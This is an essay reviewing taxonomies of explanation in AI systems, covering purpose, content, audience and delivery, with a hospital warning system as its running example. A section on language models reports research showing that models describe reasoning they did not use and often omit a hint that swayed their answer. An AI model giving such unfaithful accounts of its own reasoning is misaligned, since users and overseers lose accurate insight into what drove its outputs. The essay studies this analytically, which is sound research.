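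Some programs have answered a wider set of questions. Southwick describes Joe, an expert system by Wick and Slagle that uses the journalist's questions of who, what, where, when, why and how. Joe answers "who?" by reporting who entered a piece of data, and it answers "when?" using time stamps. These answers give the origin of the data and contain no reasoning, but they would be valuable to a nurse who suspects that a colleague typed in yesterday's weight.

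Researchers later applied the scheme to context-aware applications, which respond to data about a person's surroundings or activity. Several early applications answered only a few questions, mainly what the system was doing, which inputs it had, why it had acted and why it had not acted differently. Brian Lim and Anind Dey found that users ask a wider range of questions. Their Intelligibility Toolkit, software for adding explanations to these applications, generates answers to eight types of question.

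Sorting explanations by question lets a designer describe the types in words users understand, but the designer still has to choose among traces, justifications and the other kinds of content. Explanation A (the three measurements) and explanation B (the medical reasons they matter) both answer "why?". Explanation C (the oxygen reading that would have prevented the warning) could answer "why not?", "what if?" or a question about how to get a different result.

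### The content researchers have offered

Nunes and Jannach returned to the 190 studies they had searched for the purposes of explanations, and gave each explanation one or more labels for its content. They merged labels that expressed the same idea, such as "trade-off" and "pros and cons", and ended up with 17 kinds of content in four groups. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Group | Kinds of content | Example in the hospital |
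|---|---|---|
| User preferences and inputs | The inputs that decided the result, how well a suggestion fits the user's preferences, the importance of each feature, and how suitable the user should find the suggestion | The three measurements that most raised the score |
| Decision process | The steps taken, the general logic or domain knowledge, by-products such as a confidence figure, and the system's past performance | The share of past warnings that proved right |
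| Background information | The preferences of related users or a whole community, similar alternatives, links between features, and data from outside | A past patient with similar readings |
| Alternatives and their features | Decisive features, irrelevant features, pros and cons, and ways in which one alternative is better than another | The advantages of calling a doctor now over repeating the readings in an hour |

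The groups reflect the systems in the review, many of which recommend products. For a film recommender, the user's preferences are inputs and the films are alternatives with features, so the two groups are easy to separate. In the hospital, a patient's oxygen level is both an input to the system and a feature of the case, so a designer could put it in either group.

Still, the list covers content that the older schemes leave out. Explanation D, the record of past warnings, is not a step, a strategy or a cause, so it fits none of Southwick's types, and Lacave and Díez's three options for focus do not clearly include it. Nunes and Jannach label such content "self-reflective statistics". Explanation C fits Lacave and Díez's scheme better, because their explanations of reasoning include hypothetical cases.

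Nunes and Jannach also counted studies in which users could ask the system further questions. Of the 190 studies, 37 (about 19 per cent) let users ask why the system requested a particular input, 13 (about 7 per cent) why it had not given a particular output, and 10 (about 5 per cent) what it would do with different inputs. "Why" here has MYCIN's narrow meaning, so the figures do not show how many systems gave reasons for their outputs. Few of the systems let users explore alternatives, although answering a what-if question requires little more than running the system again with changed data.

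Most explanations covered only the option the system recommended. A few compared it with the second-best option or with a group of others, which would help a user who already had another option in mind.

### Experiments on which content works best

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports an early test of traces, justifications and strategic explanations. In a laboratory, 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that offered all three types. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

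Because the study had only 20 participants, I would treat this result as good evidence that justifications can persuade professionals, but weak evidence of how large their advantage is. The tables in Nunes and Jannach's review list the same ranking for persuasiveness from another 1995 paper on auditing, by Ye alone. That paper may draw on the same experiment, since the topic and year are the same, so I would not count it as independent confirmation without checking.

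The result for online shopping was different. In *Consumer-based decision aid that explains which to buy*, Tan, Tan and Teo (2012) studied explanations for people choosing between products. Nunes and Jannach report that traces did better than justifications and strategic explanations on effectiveness (how well people decided) and usefulness, but satisfaction did not differ.

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared explanations that answered different questions about a system. More than 200 participants saw examples of the system's inputs and outputs with automatically generated explanations, then took a test of how well they understood the system. Explanations of why the system had behaved as it did led to better understanding and more trust. Participants understood the system less well with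 explanations of why it had not behaved differently than with "why" explanations, but they still performed adequately.

These results conflict only if we expect one type of content to be best for every purpose. Ye and Johnson measured whether people came to accept a conclusion, and an auditor has good reason to accept one backed by sound professional grounds. Lim and colleagues measured whether people could work out how a system behaves. Their "why" explanations described the input conditions that produced an output, which is much closer to a trace than to a justification. Someone trying to predict a system needs to know its actual rule, even if there is no good reason for that rule.

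The tasks also differed. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. An auditor who can't check the answer has to rely on the quality of the reasons, but a shopper can often check a recommendation against their own wishes, and a trace may help by showing which wishes the system took into account. This is a plausible explanation of the advantage of traces in shopping, but confirming it would require an experiment that varies the task and keeps the explanations the same.

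Explanations with the same label may also differ in what participants read. A justification can be a paragraph of professional principles in one study and a sentence about a camera in another. Nunes and Jannach found that studies often compared explanations that differed in many respects at once and had no common baseline, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to content alone. They report mixed results even for deep explanations. In one study, deep explanations presented hierarchically made no difference to effectiveness. In another, users found deep explanations more useful and easier to use when the system supplied them in the context of the task.

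Acceptance is also a poor measure of an explanation's content when the advice might be wrong. Southwick warned that an explanation can leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them the information they would need to refute it. Ye and Johnson's result therefore supports using justifications when a designer wants users to accept sound advice. It does not show whether justifications help users notice unsound advice, which the nurse needs to do when a warning is mistaken.

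### A language model's account of its own answer

A large language model can write any of these types of explanation. If a user asks how it reached an answer, it will usually produce something that reads like a trace. MYCIN read its traces from a record, but a language model generates its account the same way it generates any other text, so the steps it describes may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

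An explanation can be wrong as a trace of how a system reached its answer and still be a good justification for that answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model had not computed the sum that way, but the school method does show that the answer is 95.

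Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the system actually did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured it in models that write out their working before they answer. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular option. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

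Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. The test also covers only influences that researchers planted, and models might report ordinary influences more or less often. Even so, the test shows that written reasoning can look complete and still omit a decisive step.

Explanations detached from a system's reasoning predate language models. Nunes and Jannach found 11 studies that generated explanations independently of the method behind the advice. Some researchers did this deliberately, because the method was too complex to explain or its owner wanted to keep it secret. Nunes and Jannach point out that such explanations may be unrelated to the system's actual reasons for a suggestion, which makes the system less transparent.

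A taxonomy can handle such cases by recording content and faithfulness separately. The model's account of the sum has the content of a trace because it describes steps, but it scores low for faithfulness. If a taxonomy admitted only faithful accounts as traces, nobody could classify a language model's explanation without first investigating how the model works internally. Users would also still read the account as a description of what the model did.

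How much faithfulness matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Suppose a language model warns a nurse about a patient and cites rapid weight gain. The nurse can weigh the patient again and consider whether the gain suggests heart failure, which is useful even if the model relied on something else. A technician looking for the source of false alarms needs to know what the model relied on, and would have to change the recorded weight, run the model again and see whether the warning disappears.

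## Who the explanation is for

An explanation can suit its purpose, contain the right information and still fail because the reader cannot follow it. Explanation A, for example, lists rapid weight gain, fast breathing and low blood oxygen. A nurse with years on a heart ward will recognise these as signs of retained fluid, but a newly qualified nurse may wonder what weight has to do with the heart, and would need some of the medical reasons in explanation B before A made sense.

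Both of them are nurses deciding whether to call a doctor, so a taxonomy that recorded the audience as "nurses" would miss the difference.

### Role and two kinds of knowledge

The word "audience" covers a person's role, their knowledge of the domain and their knowledge of how the system reasons. Role is their relation to the system: they may develop it, use it at work, regulate it or be the person its decisions concern. The hospital could have readers with many combinations of the three:

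| Person | Role | Knowledge of heart failure | Knowledge of how the system reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist on the ward | Professional user | High | Low |
| Cardiologist who helped design the score | Professional user | High | High |
| Newly qualified nurse | Professional user | Low | Low |
| Engineer who maintains the software | Developer | Low | High |
| Patient who is a retired cardiologist | Person affected | High | Low |

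The two working cardiologists differ only in what they know about the system, and the ward and retired cardiologists differ only in role. A designer therefore can't infer one of the three user characteristics from the other two.

Lacave and Díez list the two kinds of knowledge as separate properties. Their example of knowledge about reasoning is knowing terms such as prior odds and likelihood ratios, which a Bayesian network's explanation might use for one reader and avoid for another. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) further separates knowledge of AI from knowledge of data analysis. This distinction is useful for Explanation D, the record of 60 correct warnings out of 100, because a reader needs no knowledge of AI to interpret it but does need some statistics to see that the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50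 to 70 per cent.

According to the survey, domain experts rely less on explanations of single outputs because they can often decide from the raw data. They care more about how the model works overall. Domain novices prefer a system that explains the domain's concepts along with its results. AI experts ask for details of how the model performed in training and testing.

### Explaining as a separate problem

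Wick and Thompson's 1992 taxonomy treats audience as a separate dimension of explanation. As Mueller and colleagues summarise it, the taxonomy combines audience with the explanation's goal and its focus, which can be global or local. In the hospital, an engineer checking the whole scoring method would need a global explanation, while a nurse checking one warning would need a local one.

Wick and Thompson thought that explanations suited engineers better than end-users because of the way systems produced them. A conventional program produced an explanation by cutting parts from the trace of its reasoning or adding to it, so the explanation kept the structure of that reasoning. Wick and Thompson argued that explaining a solution is a different problem from finding it, and needs its own process and knowledge.

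Wick compares this with how human experts explain their reasoning. They cannot remember every step they took, so they combine the parts they remember with other knowledge, such as material from textbooks. The resulting "line of explanation" may differ from the line of reasoning.

Wick and Thompson built a prototype called REX to do the same. As Lacave and Díez describe it, the expert system solves the problem and outputs a set of clues about its reasoning. A filter selects which clues to pass to the explainer, which searches its own store of domain knowledge for concepts that connect and justify them. Another component puts the result into English.

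Separating the two processes lets a system solve a case once and explain it differently to different people. Wick suggests that if the system's method is too complicated for an end-user, the explainer can substitute a simpler one that supports the same solution. But someone has to supply the second store of knowledge, and an explanation built on a substitute method is not faithful to the method the system used, so it could mislead an engineer looking for a bug.

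Wick also reports on a 1993 workshop where participants classified explanations by the problem, how the system modelled what it reasoned about, and the solution method. They concluded that the scheme lacked two important dimensions, the user and the context, and that both interacted with the other three.

### What each role needs

Thirty years after REX, *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) proposed another scheme with three factors. Functional role is how someone will use the explanation. Audience is who that person is and what they know about the system and the domain. Capabilities, which Wick and Thompson's taxonomy did not include, are what the system can supply. For example, a decision tree can supply the rule at each branch, but a deep neural network has only the equations attached to its nodes, so it may be unable to provide what a doctor needs.

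Gilpin and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid hitting a pedestrian. A developer who wants to improve the car would ask how it interpreted its inputs. The passenger may only need to hear that the car hit the wall to save a life. A court deciding who should pay for the damage wants the rules behind the decision. Gilpin and colleagues say each explanation is useless to the other two parties, but a court might well want the developer's explanation too.

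They also discuss a system that warns of heart failure. Its users have these needs:

- Doctors want the relevant factors in order of importance, a comparison with other patients, and an account of how the prognosis would change if some factors did.
- Engineers can use partial and highly technical explanations, because they can run experiments on the model to fill the gaps.
- Patients need help with judging their own risk and deciding what to do next, sometimes urgently.
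- Regulators need to review many cases together, including the decisions that people made along the way.

Explanations A and C would cover much of the doctor's list, and D would be a start for the regulator.

Gilpin and colleagues add that an explanation should suit what its user knows. To explain a diagnosis from an X-ray, a system should point a radiologist to visual features, tell other physicians what those features mean, and give a developer the model's weights and activations. However, they assume that engineers can judge a model at both the technical and the domain level, which the hospital's software engineer could not do. They also base their account of each role's needs on examples and did not test it on users.

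Mismatches often appear when one group hands its work to another. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. The decision-makers who receive the list have other questions, such as how a feasible intervention would change the prediction. In the hospital, a doctor couldn't tell from a list with weight gain at the top whether a drug that removes fluid would lower the score.

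### How a system can represent its user

A system needs some record of who is reading, usually called a user model, to adapt an explanation. Lacave and Díez distinguish systems with no user model, systems that place users on a fixed scale, and systems that keep updating a model of each user.

With **no model** of the user, the designer imagines one reader, perhaps a beginner, and writes every explanation for that person. This requires no information about users and works well when they are alike, but it can fail when they differ. In interviews and design sessions for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers described explanations that slowed experts down and gave trainees too little guidance. One participant, who complained that everyone currently saw the same thing, sketched separate designs for the two groups.

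A system without a user model can still offer different levels of detail by scoring the importance of each rule or variable and showing only those above a threshold. The reader can lower the threshold to see more, but a novice may not realise that something useful is missing.

Some systems place users on a fixed scale of two or three levels, such as novice, advanced and expert, and need a version of the explanation for each level. Users generally choose their own level at the start. A later version of MYCIN used a finer method. Its developers rated each rule and concept for complexity and importance, and the program selected from them according to the user's experience and the amount of detail requested.

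Fixed expertise levels go out of date as people learn, and a single level per person doesn't show that someone knows some areas better than others. Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, worked on an assistant for business software whose users were often expert in one area and novices in another, so they stored a level for each area, estimated from the person's job and experience. They acknowledge that two people with the same job and experience may know different things.

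An explanation may also have two groups of readers. OPADE, an expert system that explained drug prescriptions, had doctors and nurses as direct users, but patients read its reports. It modelled both groups and needed an extra component to resolve conflicts between their requirements.

Some systems update their model of the user during use. Johanna Moore's system planned each explanation from a model of the user and the conversation so far, then waited for the user to indicate whether it was satisfactory. If it wasn't, the system tried again. EDGE, a tutor for electronic circuits, let learners interrupt and used their interruptions to revise its estimate of what they knew. Such systems need a representation of what a person can know and reliable evidence of what the current user does know, and both remain difficult to obtain. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026), which proposes explanations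 that adapt during a conversation, still lists as research questions how to represent an audience's knowledge and how to update that representation.

Siyan and colleagues found that long, jargon-filled queries can be misleading evidence of expertise. In the software assistant's past queries, experts wrote longer questions and used more jargon than intermediate users, so a system might reasonably infer expertise from those signs. But when the researchers gave people an exam to complete with the assistant's help, novices often copied the wording of the exam questions, and their queries were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more jargon. A system that relied on these signs would have given the novices short, technical answers. Lacave and Díez cite a warning that badly tailored explanations may be worse than none.

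### What the user is curious about

None of these models includes what a person wants to find out. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) classifies users by mindset, the general orientation that guides their intentions towards a system. Someone with a utilitarian mindset, such as an Airbnb host who depends on the site's ranking for income, wants to predict or control the system to reach a practical goal. Someone with an interpretive mindset wants to make sense of an experience, such as never seeing a friend's posts. Someone with a critical mindset asks ethical or legal questions, such as whether a decision was fair.

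The same nurse could have three different questions about a warning system in one week. During a shift, the nurse wants to know whether to act on a warning. Afterwards, the nurse may wonder why the system keeps flagging one patient who seems well, and at a staff meeting may ask whether the system works equally well for women. A model of the nurse's knowledge would be the same for all three questions.

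Eiband and colleagues combine users' mindset with how they gain knowledge and what they learn. Users gain knowledge by acting on the system or by receiving information from it. They may learn about one output, the system's general process, how to interact with the system, or its wider background, such as how its developers work.

Eiband and Buschek derived the framework from 222 papers, which they coded by the user questions each one stated or implied. The mindsets are therefore ones that researchers attribute to users, and the questions did not always come from real users. The framework helps expose a designer's assumptions, but it does not show how common each mindset is.

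### Does expertise change which explanation works?

To test whether designers should tailor explanations to novices and experts, researchers need both groups to do the same task with each of several explanations. If novices do best with one explanation and experts with another, each group should get its own. If both do best with the same explanation, tailoring is unnecessary, even if novices gain more from that explanation than experts do. Many experiments measure only whether one group gains more than the other.

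In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained AI models in seven scenarios, such as credit risk and product defects. Each person saw the charts once without text and once with text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised average ratings of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 and of trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The gain was largest for people with the least previous exposure to explainable AI.

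Everyone received the same text, so the experiment shows who gains from added text but not which kind of text suits which users. Participants also rated their own understanding, and people can feel they understand a model without being able to predict its behaviour. The measure of exposure may be unreliable too, since 59 per cent of these online recruits said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly, which seems high.

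In a user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants said for each problem whether they knew the answer at once, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. They then judged whether an AI's answer was correct. Those who could not solve a problem judged the answer much more accurately when they also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, or points for and against the answer than when they saw the answer alone. People who already knew the answer could check it without help. The expertise that matters may therefore change from case to case. A cardiologist might need no explanation for a textbook case of heart failure but a long one for an unusual case.

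Siyan and colleagues came closest to testing tailoring directly. Participants answered two sets of eight exam questions, with ten minutes for each set, using the standard assistant for one and a tailored version for the other. The tailored version gave novices simple, detailed answers with step-by-step directions, and gave experts short answers with more jargon. After excluding three experts who finished without help, the researchers had 13 participants. Their average scores on the questions where they consulted the assistant were:

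| Group | Participants | Standard assistant | Tailored assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5 | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediates | 4 | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts | 4 | 68.3% | 74.2% |

With so few people, these differences are weak evidence, and none is much more than half a question per person. During the exam, non-experts thought the standard assistant matched their level better, perhaps because the tailored answers were long and slow to arrive. But when four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit, they chose the tailored one as more helpful 79 per cent of the time. Siyan and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the answers, for example by switching between long and short versions.

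Other studies suggest that novices are easier to please or persuade. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated explanations more positively than experts did, though the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.082). Experts wanted more detail and completeness. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations were less likely to sway people with experience of AI, but it was unclear whether those people read the explanations better or were more sceptical.

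Scepticism can also lead to worse decisions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices on decisions about tutoring. Novices consistently followed the AI, which works well when the AI is usually right, while tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions. Neither of the explanation strategies tested significantly improved performance.

The medical evidence is mixed on whether experts or non-experts benefit more. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of AI assistance in general, found nine studies in which both groups improved by similar amounts, six in which non-experts improved more and two in which experts improved more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews research on explanations specifically. In one experiment, 118 non-experts reported better understanding, trust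 and satisfaction with counterfactual explanations than with two alternatives. In another, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Highlighting the influential parts of each scan raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not statistically significant. These two experiments do not show that explanations help non-experts more, because they used different explanations and measured different things.

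People in the same profession can also respond differently to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI predictions, then with predictions and explanations. Average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, but only 34 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of this variation is probably chance, but a designer who looked only at the average would not know that about a quarter of the dermatologists did worse with the explanations.

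There is reasonable evidence that people with less knowledge often gain more from explanations or accept them more readily. The evidence that experts and novices perform better with different explanations is much weaker.

### Whether audience is a stand-in for purpose

A sceptic could object that once the designer knows an explanation's purpose, knowing its audience adds nothing. The developer, passenger and court in the self-driving example need different explanations because they want to do different things. Gilpin and colleagues even divide their functional roles by kind of person: engineers, users, people affected and regulators. Someone who wants to find a faulty sensor needs much the same explanation whether they are a technician or a curious doctor.

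The objection is largely right about role, but it fails for knowledge, because people with the same purpose may need different explanations. The two nurses at the start of this section both want to decide whether to call a doctor, but only one of them needs to learn why weight matters. The experiment on false trust offers some support for this reply. Every participant had to judge whether an answer was correct, but the value of an explanation depended on whether the participant could solve the problem alone.

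What users know also tends to affect what they want an explanation for. In Siyan and colleagues' exam, novices and intermediates mainly used the assistant to learn, while experts mainly used it to check what they already believed. But a newly qualified nurse may only want to check a warning, and would still need it explained in simpler terms than a cardiologist would.

A taxonomy should therefore record knowledge separately from purpose, and use role mainly to guess a purpose that nobody has stated. Role also often determines what a person may see. A regulator could inspect the patient records behind the 100 past warnings in explanation D, but a patient on the ward could not.

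## How and when the explanation is delivered

Explanation A lists the three measurements behind a warning. The hospital's system could print it under every warning or show it only when a nurse presses a button. The content is the same either way, but a nurse who never presses the button never sees it. An explanation's form includes this choice and several others. The examples below are invented.

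| Choice | Options | Examples in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Text, list, graphic or argument | A sentence about the patient's weight; the three measurements, one per line; a chart of the week's weights; a claim with its evidence and the medical rule connecting them |
| Trigger | On request, automatic or adaptive | A "why?" button; a line under every warning; a line only for nurses who are new to the system |
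| Interaction | Menu, fixed questions or dialogue | A menu offering "measurements" and "past warnings"; a button marked "What would cancel this warning?"; a box for typing any question |
| Detail | One level or several | The most important measurement alone; a link from it to every reading |
| Probability | Numbers, words or both | "60 per cent"; "more likely than not"; "more likely than not (60 per cent)" |

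Explanations presented as arguments typically follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, which separates a claim from the evidence for it and from the warrant, a general rule that links the two. For example, the claim that a patient may be developing heart failure could rest on the evidence that the patient gained three kilograms in two days and the warrant that weight gained so quickly is usually fluid. The argument can also state exceptions, such as a patient who has just received fluid through a drip. A nurse who disagrees can then see which part to dispute.

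A numerical probability lets a nurse compare patients, but it may suggest more precision than the system has. Verbal labels such as "likely" are quick to read, but two nurses may understand them differently. MYCIN's displayed rules used both, putting 0.8 after "strong evidence", though the number was a degree of certainty and not strictly a probability.

Detail is the hardest of these choices to separate from content, because a shorter explanation usually conveys less. Gilbert describes BLAH, a 1980 system that deleted whatever it assumed the user already knew, then split a complicated explanation into smaller ones joined by linking phrases. The deletions changed the content, while the splitting mainly changed the presentation.

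A designer must also decide when an explanation becomes available. BBVA OpenMind's *Explainable AI Systems* distinguishes explanations given during a consultation from those given after the advice. MYCIN's WHY command worked during the consultation, before the program reached a conclusion, whereas explanation A comes with the finished warning.

### The formats researchers have used

Nunes and Jannach (2017) counted how the systems in their review presented explanations. They searched for papers in August 2016, so the counts describe about four decades of work before large language models:

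| Format | Studies |
|---|---|
| Natural language | 109 |
| Graph or tree | 19 |
| Other visualisation | 17 |
| List | 14 |
| Argument | 7 |
| Log or trace | 5 |
| Other | 4 |
| Not specified | 10 |

Few of these systems needed to compose free prose, because "natural language" includes templates, in which the program fills the gaps in a prepared sentence. The four unusual formats were speech, highlighting, database query results, and a technical language that other software would convert to a readable form.

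The review also shows that the same content can be presented in different ways. An account of the reasoning steps was by far the most common content. It appeared in 104 studies, but only five presented it as a log. Developers often turned the steps into sentences instead.

A later survey, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, covers user studies found in searches up to January 2024. Of the 85 articles that described their explanation design, 44 used interactive explanations and 42 used static ones, with one article testing both. The survey counted 21 dashboards, four chatbots, and one article in which the system spoke its explanations. Most interactive explanations therefore let people adjust or query a display rather than hold a conversation with the system.

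### Explaining before anyone asks

Expert systems usually waited for the user to request an explanation. Belkin's 1988 paper *On the Nature and Function of Explanation in Intelligent Information Retrieval* compared this with what people do. At that time, users who wanted to search a document database often visited an intermediary, a specialist who discussed the problem with them and ran the search.

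Belkin's scheme starts from clarity, meaning that the user understands how the system works and what it contains. It has three parts:

- Functions are the goals of clarifying something. An intermediary may want to teach the user enough about the system to search effectively, make the plan for the session plain, state how the intermediary understands the user and the problem, or check that the system suits the problem.
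- Forms are explanation and description. One can explain what has happened, what is happening, what will happen next, the process itself or the database. One can describe how each party sees the world, the task, the system, the other party and themselves.
- Modes are the ways in which clarification comes about. It may be implicit in the conventions of conversation, requested by the user, or offered unprompted. The process may also make itself clear, or one party may leave control to the other.

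Belkin's functions correspond to an explanation's purpose, the forms mostly to its content, and the modes mainly to what triggers it. The best form and mode depend on the relationship between the parties, how familiar they are with each other and the system, how well they understand the problem, how complex the system and problem are, and how urgent or important the problem is.

Belkin and colleagues transcribed audio recordings of about 100 real conversations between users and intermediaries, divided them into utterances and coded the purpose of each one. Most of the conversations were about document searches, and some were advisory sessions. In one conversation, the intermediary learnt that the visitor taught at a Canadian university and immediately mentioned the basic charge of ten pounds. Another intermediary recommended an index of social science articles, then warned that it could be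 searched only by words in titles, so a search for "forestry" would miss an article whose title mentioned a plantation.

Most clarification was unprompted, as in these two examples. Users rarely asked for it, and when they did, it was often a sign that the conversation had gone wrong, because they expected to hear what they needed before a problem arose. Both sides also seemed to believe that newcomers do not know what needs explaining.

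Intermediaries decided what to explain by comparing what a user ought to know with what they thought this user knew. They formed that impression early, from a few questions and strong stereotypes about types of user, and corrected it as they went. They expected more knowledge from someone with a complex topic, who might need to understand the details of search logic. Explicit clarification almost disappeared with long-standing users until something unfamiliar came up.

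Belkin concluded that explaining on request and after the event was generally unsuitable for systems that help people search for documents. Such a system could instead display the plan for the whole session from the start and open a window with relevant information whenever the topic changed. The user should still be able to ask for an explanation at any point.

Belkin called these results preliminary and gave an approximate order of frequency without counts. The recordings show what intermediaries did, but not whether users would have searched worse without the unprompted help. The pattern also depended on who was the expert. Intermediaries usually led because they knew the database, but when the conversation turned to the user's own subject, the user took charge and could ask for clarification.

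The study therefore gives a reason to doubt systems that explain only on request, especially for newcomers. Suppose the hospital's system reuses yesterday's weight when nobody has entered today's. A nurse who doesn't know this has no reason to ask, and could mistake an outdated warning for a new one. An experienced nurse might need only a small mark beside the old weight.

### The effort of getting an explanation

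In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed experiments on explanations, mainly in knowledge-based systems. They interpreted the results partly through theories of cognitive effort, which hold that people weigh the likely benefit of information against the work of getting it. They concluded that explanations matter to users when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they lack a fact they need to help solve the problem. Even then, users will ignore an explanation that takes too much effort to reach.

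Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing explanations automatically where this would be fairly unobtrusive, and linking to them otherwise. They also recommended case-specific explanations over generic ones, and thought that adequate justification, in Toulmin's sense, should make explanations more persuasive.

This advice is a reason to separate an explanation's content and presentation from its provision, meaning how the user gets it. The medical reasons in explanation B could be clear and well illustrated but go unread because a nurse has to leave the patient's record and search a manual for them. If nobody reads an explanation, the designer should check how many steps it takes to reach before rewriting it.

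The number of requests is therefore also a poor measure of how many people need an explanation. Nunes and Jannach cite a study by Gregor in which people used explanations more, and found them more helpful, when they had to solve a problem together with the system. Problem-solving performance also rose with more frequent use of explanations. A nurse who has to combine the system's score with a physical examination may have more reason to open an explanation than one who only passes warnings to a doctor.

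Automatic explanations take up every user's time, because everyone has to read or skip them. Nunes and Jannach found that explanations mostly reduced efficiency, which they attribute to the extra information people had to process. A few seconds per warning may be worth it to avoid a mistake, but a nurse who has seen the same line fifty times may stop reading it and miss a change.

Links let readers decide how much more explanation they want. In *User-Tailored Hypermedia Explanations*, de Rosis, De Carolis and Pizzutilo describe a statistics package that uses links to explain concepts. They combined the links with a model of the user, partly because letting readers move to another explanation makes it less difficult to guess in advance what they need.

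An adaptive trigger would show an explanation only when the user is likely to want it. This requires some sign that the user is puzzled, and few systems do anything similar. In Nunes and Jannach's review, only 16 of the 190 studies (8 per cent) involved explanations that were adapted in any way to the user's expertise or situation.

### Explanation as a dialogue

According to Gilbert, people usually want an explanation when something conflicts with what they expected or believe, and they ask someone else only after failing to explain it themselves. A system with an accurate enough model of its user could predict this failure and offer an explanation without being asked, though Gilbert doubted that user models would be that accurate.

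Gilbert also found it puzzling that, across studies, people often explain things to each other in conversation but seldom ask computers for explanations, even in experiments where a hidden person plays the computer. Gilbert suggested that users don't expect computers to explain well, that they give commands because talking to a machine feels strange, and that most systems had nothing illuminating to offer. Better explanations would immediately remove only the last of these obstacles, and users would also have to learn that asking was worthwhile.

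Gilbert proposed that the user and system develop the explanation together, instead of the system preparing a single perfect answer. One strategy is to assume that the listener already knows everything necessary and wait for a question if that is wrong. Gilbert uses an abstract example to show how such mistakes can correct themselves, and a hospital case can make it more concrete.

Suppose the system assumes that a nurse knows rapid weight gain usually means retained fluid, so it displays only that the patient has gained three kilograms. The nurse recorded the weight and already knew about the gain, but had not connected it with fluid. If the nurse works out the connection and types "so that's fluid", the system can infer that its assumption was wrong and that the nurse now understands. If the nurse types "why does that matter?", the system can explain the connection. In the first case, a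 reader of the exchange might find it hard to say which party explained the warning.

The interface has to allow such corrections. People can usually take over a conversation at the end of a clause, but most computer systems of the time displayed a whole message before the user could respond. Gilbert recommended giving users frequent chances to interrupt. The system could also keep the plan behind each explanation, so that it could find the part the user had questioned, explain it differently and then resume.

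Assuming users already have the relevant knowledge saves time, but it relies on them to ask questions, which Gilbert's own review suggests they seldom do with computers. It seems least suitable for Belkin's newcomers, who did not know what they were missing. But Gilbert makes an exception for teaching, and Belkin found that intermediaries' clarifications often served to teach. A designer could reasonably follow Belkin for a nurse's first few shifts by explaining the basics unprompted, then follow Gilbert.

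Johnson and Johnson (1992), in *Explanation Facilities and Interactive Systems*, add evidence about the order in which people explain things, drawn from questionnaires and from observing novices carry out tasks with an expert's help. The expert first tried to find out what the novice knew, then defined the key terms for complete beginners and looked for particular gaps in what other novices knew. The exchange ended when the expert was satisfied that the novice understood, or when either of them lost interest.

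Facts generally came first and instructions later. Causal explanations came mostly at the end of a task, as reasons for what had happened, and made up only 17 per cent of the total. Another 20 per cent consisted solely of instructions. These proportions come from novices learning tasks, so they may not apply to people judging a system's advice. But they suggest that a designer who provides only causal explanations will leave out much of what people ordinarily call explaining.

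Johnson and Johnson predicted that the same sequence would repeat within each stage of a task. A novice choosing a statistical test, for example, would hear facts about it, then usually an analogy, then instructions, and finally the reasons for the choice. They were still testing this prediction when they published it. If the prediction holds in the hospital, the system could first state what a warning means, then list what to check, and give the medical reasons once the nurse has dealt with the patient.

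They also warned against copying human dialogue too closely, because users expect different things from a computer and the computer may be unable to detect whether they understood its explanation. Large language models have made it much easier to accept questions in any wording and to rephrase answers, but judging what the user knows is still difficult, as the novices in Siyan and colleagues' exam showed.

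### Separating the effects of form and content

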